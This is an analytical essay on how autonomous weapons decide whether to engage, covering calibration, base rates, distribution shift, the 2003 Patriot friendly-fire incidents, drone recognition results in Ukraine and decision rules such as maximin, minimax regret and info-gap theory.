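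Saying that a weapon maximises utility tells us little until someone fixes the list of outcomes. If the list can be made detailed enough, almost any behaviour fits some utility function, including a preference for hitting whatever comes first. Once the list is fixed, people can infer from the weapon's choices how it weighs the outcomes against each other, and examine those weights. For example, a rule that treats a false engagement as nine times as bad as a hit is good has a threshold of 0.9. If the commander thinks a false engagement is a hundred times as bad, the threshold should be 0.99.

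Such an examination is harder when a language model makes the choices. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, used one at the German Aerospace Center to assign simulated interceptors to incoming targets. Conventional software for this task needs explicit weights for distance, closing speed, threat level and relevance to the mission, which they considered brittle and too dependent on the scenario. The language model received the same data and returned assignments without preset weights, so an officer had no table of values to read or correct. An engineer could still try to infer the model's values by presenting many similar scenarios and recording its choices. But if those choices changed when only the wording of the scenario changed, no single utility function would describe them.

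## When the weapon's information is wrong

An engagement threshold of 0.90 works as intended only if the weapon's probability estimate is roughly accurate. Noisy sensors, badly calibrated software, rare targets, unfamiliar conditions and enemy deception can all make that estimate wrong. Whether the result is a missed target or a false engagement depends on the kind of error, and often on whether the designers allowed for it.

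### Noise and calibration

Haze, vibration and poor light make sensor readings vary even when the object stays the same. Suppose a weapon gives each object a score. Valid targets score 3 on average and other objects score 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so about two-thirds of scores in each group fall within one point of its average. If half the objects are targets, an object that scores about 2.2 has a 0.90 probability of being a valid target. A weapon that attacks only objects with at least that score misses 22 percent of targets and attacks 1.3 percent of other objects.

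If fog increases the noise by half and the software keeps the old cut-off, it misses 30 percent of targets and attacks 6.8 percent of other objects, about five times as many as before. Software that measured the extra noise would raise the cut-off to about 3.1, missing 54 percent of targets but attacking only 1.8 percent of other objects. When the software corrects for the noise, the main effect is therefore more missed targets rather than more attacks on other objects.

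Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. To check it, engineers can count how many of the objects that the software rated at about 0.95 were valid targets. Suppose only 80 percent were. If a valid hit is worth 1 and a false engagement −9, as before, each attack has an expected utility of −1.0 instead of the 0.50 that the weapon calculates. An underconfident weapon, which reports 0.85 when it is right 95 percent of the time, holds fire on targets that were worth attacking.

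Engineers who know about a calibration error can correct it by finding the reported value that corresponds to an actual probability of 0.90 and using that as the cut-off. But good calibration alone does not make software useful. If one vehicle in a hundred is a target, software that reported 0.01 for every vehicle would be perfectly calibrated but would never find a target.

### Rare targets

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are on the roads in a search area and 10 of them are valid targets. A detector flags 95 percent of targets and 2 percent of other vehicles. On average it flags 9.5 targets and 19.8 other vehicles, about 29 in all, so 32 percent of the flagged vehicles are valid targets. Attacking a flagged vehicle has an expected utility of about −5.8.

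The general formula is

$$p = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of objects that are targets, $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. For $p$ to reach 0.90 with the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

The software may have the wrong value of $\pi$. If engineers trained it on equal numbers of targets and other vehicles, a flagged vehicle in the training set had a 98 percent chance of being a target. The software would still report about 98 percent on a road where the true figure was 32 percent. Designers can correct this if they know the share of targets, but that share may be very different in a military convoy and in a market town a few kilometres away. A loitering weapon that moves from the convoy to the town needs a stricter cut-off, even though its sensor works as well as before.

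### Conditions that differ from the tests

The same example of 1,000 vehicles illustrates what happens when conditions change after testing. Each of the last three rows shows a hypothetical change to the case with ten targets.

| Situation | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flagged objects that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of the vehicles are targets | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 10 of the vehicles are targets | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
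| False alarms rise from 2% to 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| New paint cuts the hit rate to 60% | 6 | 19.8 | 23% |
| The enemy adds 50 decoys, each with a 60% chance of fooling the detector | 9.5 | 49.8 | 16% |

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. It can change the hit rate, the false-alarm rate or both. Colijn and Podar (2025) explained in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that developers commonly split one dataset at random into training and testing parts. The test pictures then come from the same places and seasons as the training pictures, so a good result is weak evidence of how the system will perform in later conditions that differ. They gave changes in uniforms during a long war as an example of such a shift. Their paper does not measure how much accuracy falls.

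The usual remedy is to retrain the software. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples, and then updates all the sensors remotely. According to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, the Ukrainian government opened a secure facility in 2026 where companies can train and test models on realistic battlefield data. A weapon that has lost its link can't receive updates until it returns, and many of these weapons are not meant to.

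Recognition software can also be confidently wrong about kinds of object it doesn't know. If it sorts everything into a fixed list of classes, it has to divide 100 percent of the probability among them. With only launchers, trucks and cars on the list, a tractor with a raised loader may be labeled "launcher, 93 percent" because it looks even less like a truck or a car. An "other" class helps mainly with the kinds of object that engineers thought to put in it. CSIS reported that ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition module, can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and several kinds of military equipment, but did not report how it classifies a tractor or a bus.

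Designers could add a separate test that makes the weapon hold fire on anything too unlike its training images. This would prevent some false engagements, but the weapon would also ignore a real target of a new type.

An enemy can manipulate what the sensor detects, using decoys to cause false engagements and camouflage to cause missed targets. The false-alarm rate from tests on ordinary traffic is a poor predictor of either error, because an enemy will pick whatever fools the software most often.

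CSIS says in its summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage, but in its detailed discussion it lists them among the most pressing problems for recognition software. It gives no error rate for either. The detailed discussion deserves more weight because CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who had little reason to exaggerate their own systems' weaknesses.

### The optimiser's curse

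When there are many options, the one with the highest estimate tends to be worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average, because it is often one whose error happened to be large and positive. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper.

Suppose a weapon compares 20 candidate targets that are all equally worthless, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the top candidate looks about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is, compared with about 1.2 for five candidates and 2.5 for a hundred. Having more candidates also makes it more likely that a worthless one will pass a fixed threshold. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the true value, a single candidate has a 2.3 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 37 percent. A weapon that searches more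 widely for a better target therefore has more chances to mistake a worthless candidate for a valuable one.

Smith and Winkler's remedy pulls each estimate towards the average before comparing them. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway to the average. In the example above, the true values are identical, so every estimate should move all the way to the average, leaving no reason to prefer any candidate. The rare-target formula makes the same kind of correction, because it starts from the share of vehicles that are targets and adjusts for the evidence. The correction depends on knowing how much the true values vary, which a weapon in a new area may estimate poorly.

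The curse can also affect people who buy weapons. An army that tests 20 detectors and picks the one with the best result should expect it to do somewhat worse in the field than it did in the test, even if the conditions are identical.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each attack. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Humans were nominally supervising the system in both incidents.

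On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the descending aircraft's flight profile met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

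The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They received no reply from the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" system, which answers a radio query from friendly forces. The system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about. The Patriot battery could also have sent an unencrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and little information about other aircraft in the area. The British document calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

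According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), by John Hawley, a psychologist who led the US Army Research Laboratory's work on Patriot operators after the shootdowns, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The two figures may have different starting points. Either way, the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

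US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A crew that expects a missile to hit it has good reason to accept a low engagement threshold, as with a ship's gun. But a low threshold is dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. In its review of Patriot, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". The board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and better suited to heavy missile attacks.

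Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 coalition flights, but 18 percent of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements can show that something is badly wrong but are too few to measure calibration precisely. A system that was right 95 percent of the time would make at least two errors in 11 engagements about one time in ten, and a system that was right 99 percent of the time would do so about one time in 200.

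On 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the US Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Another battery also made it seconds later. Each report made the operators more confident that they were all tracking the same hostile missile, and the command centre ordered two launches.

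Hawley (2017) gave a different account in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before Patriot fired. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked onto the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

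The accounts disagree about whether the officer meant to fire and whether the original track was the aircraft. In both, people trusted a wrong classification too much. In Central Command's account, they also treated the second battery's report as independent evidence, although two similar radars running similar software can make the same mistake for the same reason. In Hawley's account, the standby arrangement failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what the automatic mode would do.

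Hawley traced the trouble to the automatic mode's logic, which its designers had adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Operational tests before the war had revealed classification errors, but upgrades did not fully fix them and crews did not learn about them in training. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could.

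After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval. No more missiles arrived during the invasion, so the new rule did no harm. The Army later changed the software and increased oversight of firing decisions. It also trained crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question Patriot's classifications. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended checking the friend-or-foe equipment after every take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way it could fail.

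These changes did not solve the problem. In a test of the new software that ended in 2006, Hawley's team still saw simulated friendly fire far too often. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors kept appearing in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated weapon is in practice fully automated if its crew is poorly trained.

### Recognition in the field, 2025 and 2026

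Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in 2025 that the country's Avengers platform, which finds military equipment in drone video, could identify 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment, taking 2.2 seconds per item. In August 2026 the ministry gave the same 70 percent rate for a detection system trained on the platform, which by then was processing more than 100,000 video streams a month, according to Janes.

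The ministry's figures do not include a false-alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 vehicles were targets, a system with a 70 percent hit rate and a 2 percent false-alarm rate would be right about only 26 percent of the vehicles it flagged. With a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, it would be right about 88 percent. An analyst can use either system, because a person can discard the mistakes. Under a threshold of 0.90, however, neither system's flag alone would justify an attack. The readable code that Katola reported from the drone wreckage in Zaporizhzhia would not reveal the software's error rates unless somebody ran it on pictures with known contents.

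CSIS reported that recognition range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre, or two kilometres in the best conditions, and that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. This is a large military gain, but the success rate mainly measures whether a drone reaches a target that an operator has already chosen. CSIS's sources counted a hit within a "reasonable radius" as good enough.

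The same difficulty applies to Bumblebee, a small attack drone from a company backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its sales pamphlet claims direct hits in more than 70 percent of autonomous final approaches, according to DroneXL (2026), and more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Janes had better access to a US Army evaluation of a later version that intercepts other drones. An operator said that the software had more trouble recognising a drone against trees than against the sky, and an officer described significant improvement over nine weeks. Janes gave no overall success rate, but reported that in a few attempts the interceptor flew past its target before hitting it.

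Results for the HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, varied widely between settings. It reached its target in 5 of 14 evaluated front-line missions in Ukraine, according to Europarabct, although Helsing claimed hit rates close to 100 percent in trials elsewhere. In a 2026 US Army exercise in Lithuania, it hit 15 of 17 targets, according to UNITED24 Media. A German Defence Ministry presentation described by the Kyiv Post said that the drones for Ukraine lacked the components for their AI functions, and that only a quarter had been able to launch in one unit's tests. The front-line result is therefore weak evidence of distribution shift, because it depends very little on how well the drone's AI recognises targets.

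Helsing (2026) disputed the reports of poor performance and said that the unit that tested the HX-2 drone had asked for over 1,000 more. The company had told Janes that Ukraine would not use the drone's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian places such as kindergartens.

### One error, many weapons

Identical weapons running the same software tend to make the same mistake when they encounter the same object in the same conditions. A gap in the training data would affect all of them, whatever their viewing angles. Suppose ten drones fly over a civilian vehicle, and each has a 2 percent chance of classifying it as a target. If their errors are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one attacks and almost no chance that all ten do. If their errors are identical, there is a 2 percent chance that all ten attack and a 98 percent chance that none does. The average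 number of attacks is 0.2 in both cases, so the likelihood of all ten attacking can't be determined from the average error rate alone.

Shared software can also spread improvements. David Whetham and Kenneth Payne, writing for Defence in Depth, a blog from King's College London, pointed out that linked machines could all learn from a single mistake almost immediately. Human units rarely do, as the Patriot training record shows. But somebody has to notice the mistake, which is harder when the weapon sends back no video, and the correction can't reach a weapon already flying without a link.

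### Comparing weapons with human shooters

Humans also attack the wrong targets. On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, according to the GAO (1997), the US Congress's audit office. The day after the Tornado was lost, an A-10 aircraft fired on US Marines in Nasiriyah. In the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), investigators blamed factors including poor communications and a changing battle plan, and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had. The Defense Science Board also mentions an American aircraft that attacked a Patriot battery by mistake.

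In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes making such an error himself. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. He authorised fire on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. He thinks that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but that close ground combat requires human judgement that computers cannot replace. His own case is awkward for this argument, because human judgement failed. It also suggests that observers can share an error, because people who expect an enemy may all interpret the same movement as the enemy.

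Pilling's (2015) review for the Australian defence department, *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, summarised arguments for and against autonomous weapons. Supporters argue that machines do not panic or take revenge, and that they have less reason to shoot first because they can be put at risk. An expendable drone can therefore use a higher threshold for firing than a frightened soldier or a Patriot crew defending itself, but this advantage largely disappears if the drone is protecting people. Critics argue that only humans can interpret behaviour well enough to decide whether a particular person is a lawful target.

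A human may also hold fire when every formal condition for an attack is met. Whetham and Payne cited Admiral Woodward, who commanded the British fleet during the Falklands War in 1982. An aircraft with an apparently hostile profile approached on an intercept course, and he had legal permission to shoot it down. He held fire, and the aircraft turned out to be a Brazilian airliner. A weapon could have done the same if its designers had accounted for the possibility of an airliner there, but Woodward could hold fire without anyone having anticipated it. Neither this incident nor the friendly-fire cases establish how often commanders show such restraint or fail to.

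A fair comparison would give people and machines the same objects, in the same proportions, with similar information and time. It would count missed targets as well as false engagements, since a shooter who never fires makes no false engagements. It would also count correct decisions to hold fire. Patriot's 18 percent cannot be compared with the A-10 incident, because nobody has said how many times A-10 pilots fired correctly or decided not to fire. Researchers should also test people advised by the software, because the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon may be an operator with the same detector. A weapon that made fewer errors per attack could still cause more harm overall if its low cost led armies to attack far more often.

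To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon attacks fewer than one in 1,000 non-targets, testers would need to present it with about 3,000 independent non-targets and see it attack none. If all 3,000 were ordinary cars in good weather, the result would not apply to tractors, decoys or fog.

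## Deciding without reliable probabilities

When a weapon meets conditions that its tests did not cover, nobody knows how reliable its reported probabilities are. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Some use no probabilities, and others use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. These rules can lead to different actions given the same facts.

### Risk and ambiguity

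In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they cannot. The chance of rolling a seven with two fair dice is a risk. Whether the enemy has started moving rockets in farm vehicles is uncertain in Knight's sense, because there are no past cases to count. Decision theorists now usually call this ambiguity, a term from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

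The standard illustration uses two urns of 100 balls. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No probabilities are consistent with both preferences. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has less than a 50 percent chance in the second, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 100 percent. Ellsberg argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that they follow a simple rule other than maximising expected utility.

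The effect may be weaker than the urns suggest. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) compared experimental choices with known and unknown probabilities and found that people were equally consistent with expected utility in both cases. But individuals differed a great deal, and there was more scope for rival theories to explain the choices when the probabilities were unknown. Neither finding settles what a weapon should do, because people can consistently make bad choices.

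### One table, several rules

Suppose a drone has detected a vehicle that is either a rocket launcher or a civilian vehicle. It can attack, hold fire and leave, or keep tracking. Holding fire no longer scores 0 in every case, because a launcher that gets away may fire its rockets. Tracking uses fuel and time, and the launcher may still escape.

| Action | If a launcher | If a civilian vehicle | Worst score | Largest regret | Average at equal probabilities |
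|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 | −90 | −90 | 90 | −40 |
| Hold fire | −16 | 0 | −16 | 26 | −8 |
| Keep tracking | −12 | −8 | −12 | 22 | −10 |

If the probability of a launcher were reliable, the drone could choose the action with the highest expected utility. It should hold fire if that probability is below about 0.67, track if it is between about 0.67 and 0.79, and attack if it is higher.

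Maximin takes the action with the best worst score, so it selects tracking, at −12. Minimax regret takes the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an action's score and the best score available in the same circumstances. If the vehicle is a launcher, holding fire has a regret of 26, because attacking would have scored 10 instead of −16. Tracking's maximum regret is the smallest, at 22, so both rules select it here, but they can disagree in other cases. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) traces maximin to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1950 and minimax regret to his colleague Leonard Savage in 1951.

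A much older rule, associated with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every possibility the same probability. It selects holding fire, at −8. But the answer depends on how someone divided up the possibilities. If the drone's library lists four models of launcher and has one entry for civilian vehicles, equal probabilities put the chance of a launcher at 0.80, and the drone attacks. *Info-Gap Approach to Multi Agent Search Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sisso, Shima and Ben-Haim, 2016) cites another objection, from the mathematician Glenn Shafer, that the rule treats having no idea of the chances as if it were knowing that they are equal.

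Often people know something about the probability, but not enough to name one figure. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave the conditions under which a chooser acts as if it had a whole set $P$ of probabilities and solved

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{p \in P}\ E_p[u(a)]$$

For each action $a$, the chooser calculates the expected utility under the least favourable probability distribution in the set, then takes the action with the highest result. Engineers use the same idea and call it distributionally robust optimisation. In the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), the "ambiguity set" contains the distributions that fit the available information.

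If the drone's designers think the chance of a launcher lies between 0.80 and 0.99, the minimum scores are −10 for attacking, −11.96 for tracking and −15.84 for holding fire, so the drone attacks. If they lower the bottom of the range to 0.50, the minimum score for attacking drops to −40 and the other two stay the same, so the drone tracks.

The first of these decisions is better supported than the second. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes choices that are at least as good under every probability in the set from choices that only have a higher minimum expected score. Attacking beats both alternatives at every probability between 0.80 and 0.99, so anyone who accepts the scores and the range should accept the attack. In the wider range, holding fire is best at low probabilities, tracking at intermediate ones and attacking at high ones. Tracking is the best choice only if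 one also accepts that each option should be judged at its least favourable probability.

Info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result. Nobody can say how wrong the estimate is, but Ben-Haim (2018), in *WEI-WUV for Assessing Force Effectiveness*, pointed out that one can calculate how wrong it could be before the result became unacceptable. If $\tilde p$ is the estimate and $r$ the required expected utility, the robustness of an action is

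$$\hat h(a) = \max\{h : E_p[u(a)] \ge r \ \text{ for every } p \text{ within } h \text{ of } \tilde p\}$$

and the chooser takes the most robust action. This is called robust satisficing, since it secures a good enough result against the largest possible error. Unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, it needs no fixed range.

The rule does need designers to set a minimum expected utility. Suppose the drone's estimate is 0.90. If the minimum is −10, only attacking meets it, and it does so as long as the estimate is no more than 0.10 too high. If the minimum is −12, attacking meets it as long as the estimate is no more than 0.12 too high, but tracking meets it however wrong the estimate is, because its expected utility is never below −12. Lowering the minimum by two points therefore changes the rule's choice from attacking to tracking.

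Info-gap theory also needs a meaningful estimate. *Info-Gap Decision Theory Campaign*, a critic's website, quotes a review of the theory's uses in ecology that warned against making it the default under severe uncertainty. If the software has never seen a tractor with a raised loader, its 0.90 may be little better than a random number, and distance from a random number is not a useful measure of safety. If the software had reported 0.60, the requirement of −10 would have led to holding fire.

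### What the designers decide before launch

The same table of scores can lead the drone to attack, hold fire or track, depending on the decision rule and the range or requirement used with it. Sensor data cannot determine which of these to use, so someone has to decide beforehand how much weight to give the worst case, and that decision is final when the drone operates unsupervised.

The choice of range is partly technical, but it also depends on value judgments. With the upper end at 0.99, the drone attacks if the lower end is above about 0.78. Suppose engineers have tested the software in five settings, and the chance that a positive match was really a launcher was at least 0.80 in four of them but 0.50 in thick fog. The drone attacks only if the engineers leave out the fog result. How unlikely fog has to be before they may ignore it depends on how bad a mistake would be, and therefore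 on the values that the table was already supposed to contain.

A worst-case rule can also be less restrained than other rules. Suppose a ship's gun must decide about an incoming object. Attacking scores 10 if the object is a missile and −90 if it is harmless. Holding fire scores −200 if it is a missile and 0 if it is harmless, and taking another look scores −150 and −8 respectively. Maximin selects the action whose worst score is highest, which here is attacking. The gun would therefore fire at every such object, even if only one in a million were a missile, because maximin does not use probabilities. Whether the rule protects or endangers civilians depends on which outcome has the lowest score.

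Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that the tolerable level of risk should depend on the likelihood and severity of harm, the community's appetite for risk, and the strength of the knowledge behind the estimates. The last factor accounts for ambiguity, since two weapons could have the same estimated error rate when one estimate rests on years of data and the other on a few trials. They want a forum of many interested parties to set the thresholds, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when the weapons are used internationally. An army could still record the decision rule and range of probabilities it chose, so that a commander would know which judgement was built into the weapon.

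### Robust plans for allocation and search

The numbers used in weapon-target assignment are also ambiguous. *The weapon target assignment problem under uncertainty* notes that planners take them from training, tests, exercises, past battles and personal experience, and that the first strikes can make later information worse because surviving targets scatter and camouflage themselves. Worse information weakens the case for firing in rounds, which looked strong in simulations where every check between rounds was correct.

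Park and El-Amine (2023), in *The Robust Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, built three versions of the problem with uncertain target information. One looks for the best average result, one for the best worst case and one for the smallest maximum regret. These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose two weapons each have a 0.5 probability of destroying their target. One target is worth 6, and the other is a launcher worth 13 if loaded and 6 if empty. Sending one weapon at each target leaves an expected surviving target value of 9.5 if the launcher is loaded and 6 if it is empty. Sending both at the launcher leaves 9.25 or 7.5. The worst-case rule therefore sends both at the launcher, because 9.25 is lower than 9.5. However, that choice leaves only 0.25 less than the alternative if the launcher is loaded, and 1.5 more if it is empty. Minimising the maximum regret therefore means sending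 one weapon at each target, as does averaging the two cases equally.

Park and El-Amine likewise found the regret version less conservative than the others, but much harder to compute. A planner can turn the average and worst-case versions into ordinary assignment problems. To calculate regret, the planner must compare each plan with the best possible plan for every combination of facts, and 20 targets with two possible values each give about a million combinations. Park and El-Amine's methods avoid listing every combination and solved most of their test problems in reasonable time, which is good enough for a headquarters but perhaps not for a drone.

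A simpler kind of insurance is to set a minimum probability of destroying each target. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* adds this constraint because a good average can hide a poor chance against a target that the defender must destroy. If each weapon hits with probability 0.5 and the minimum is 95 percent, the planner has to send five. However, the guarantee depends on the 0.5 being accurate. If the true figure is 0.4, five weapons give a 92 percent chance, and the planner needs a sixth.

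Sisso and colleagues compared info-gap plans, which are chosen for robustness, with expected-utility plans in a simulated search. Three aircraft had three minutes to find one target among 15 patches of ground, using a map of estimated probabilities that might be wrong. Over 500 random scenarios with a required 50 percent chance of success, the info-gap plans tolerated map errors about 5 percent larger on average, with practically the same expected utility. In 14 percent of scenarios the expected-utility plan was more robust, because the planning algorithm was not guaranteed to find the best plans.

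This protection against error usually requires giving up little expected utility, but the protection is small, and when the requirement is low, the loss can outweigh it. In one scenario, a plan designed to secure only a 10 percent chance of success could tolerate 1 percent more error at that level than a plan designed for 50 percent, but its expected utility was about a third lower.

Sisso and colleagues' results also depended on the kind of error they allowed for. In a smaller search of four patches, with estimated chances of 45, 5, 15 and 35 percent, the expected-utility plan covered the two most likely patches and had a 67 percent chance of success. When they limited the total error across the map, the most robust plan also covered the third most likely patch and had a 64 percent chance of success. When they limited the error in each patch separately, the most robust plan was the same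 as the expected-utility plan. They concluded that a planner with very reliable data may be right to maximise expected utility.

### Paralysis

A weapon that chooses by the worst case may never do anything useful. Under plain maximin, the drone in the first table keeps tracking however good its pictures become, because even a 99.9 percent chance of a launcher leaves some chance that the vehicle is civilian. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a similar problem for a planner who knows how much welfare an existing policy produces but can only put limits on how much a proposed one would produce. Under maximin the planner keeps the existing policy whatever the vote, but under minimax regret, if the existing policy yields an average welfare of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the planner switches once more than 60 percent of people prefer the new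 one. *Learning Against Nature* reports a similar contrast in how the two rules treat evidence, with maximin typically leading to no learning.

Another reply is to keep the worst-case rule but rule out possibilities as evidence comes in. Choi and Li (2025) tested this in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* with a simulated surveillance aircraft, which is not a weapon but faces much the same problem. The aircraft moved among 12 locations, each with one of three types of threat, and chose among four ways of sensing. Three of the sensing methods worked well against particular threats, and the fourth was the safe choice when the threat was unknown.

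One planner always assumed the worst of the three types. Another assumed the most probable type was the true one. The third also assumed the worst, but it ruled out a type at a location once that type's probability was low enough, and committed to a type once its probability was high enough. A second test used less regular sensor readings and different penalties. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

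| Planner | Times exposed, first test | Total reward, first test | Times exposed, second test | Total reward, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst type | 90 | 191 | 88 | −1,998 |
| Most probable type | 241 | −7,782 | 109 | −154 |
| Worst type still on the list | 39 | 9,861 | 77 | 4,417 |

The first planner used only the safe sensing method. It collected little information and was less safe than the third planner, which could use knowledge of the threat to pick a better method. In the second test, the first planner did worse overall than the planner that acted on its best guess.

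These results are good evidence against planning for a fixed worst case, but weaker evidence against expected utility. The second planner acted as though its best guess were certain, instead of maximising expected utility over all three types. A planner that weighed all three by their probabilities might have avoided many of its exposures. The aircraft also had plenty of time. Its lists shrank quickly over roughly the first 500 of 2,000 steps, whereas a munition with a few minutes of fuel can make only a few observations. A type removed from the list never returns, so an early mistake is permanent.

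### Predictable caution and randomised choice

An enemy who knows that a weapon holds back when it is unsure has a reason to keep it unsure. Enemies have a similar reason to exploit any fixed rule they know, including expected utility. Suppose one drone can watch one of two crossings, and an enemy convoy does 10 points of damage if it gets through at the first and 6 at the second. Always watching the first limits the worst loss to 6, but an enemy who knows this will use the second crossing and cause that loss each time. If the drone instead watches the first crossing with probability 0.625 and the second otherwise, the expected loss is 3.75 whichever crossing the enemy uses, even if the enemy knows these probabilities.

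Game theory's standard reply to an adversary who exploits predictable decisions is to randomise. *Identification Design* (2025) proves a related result for choices between treatments whose effects are uncertain. Someone who controls what evidence is available can manipulate a decision maker who minimises regret, but only if the decision maker refuses to randomise. The paper adds that policymakers seldom randomise.

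Randomising whether to attack is much harder to defend. In the launcher table, the mixture with the smallest maximum regret attacks with probability 0.135 and tracks otherwise, which lowers the maximum regret from 22 to about 19. A drone following it would attack about one in seven of the vehicles it had no information about, which conflicts with the legal presumption of civilian status in case of doubt. Designers can avoid this by making the engagement threshold a constraint and randomising only among harmless options, such as which crossing to watch. An officer could then predict what the drone would attack but not where it would be, and some commanders may find even this unpredictability hard to accept.

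A group of weapons can split between options instead of choosing one at random. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that minimax regret favours splitting when a planner can treat parts of a population differently. Suppose drones would find their targets 40 to 70 percent of the time in one area and 30 to 90 percent of the time in another. Maximin sends them all to the first area, which has the higher minimum. Minimax regret sends five-ninths of them to the second. With this split, the group's success rate can fall at most about 22 percentage points short of the best plan's, and this maximum is the same whichever area turns out to be better. If all the drones go to the first area, the shortfall could be 50 points.

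In *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated how an observant enemy can exploit predictable plans. Their planners placed 20 military assets, such as aircraft and supplies, among five bases in the Indo-Pacific. When a planner filled the most valuable bases first and the enemy concentrated on them, readiness fell by 57 percent. A planner that weighted each base's value by the expected threat was up to 20 percent more efficient.

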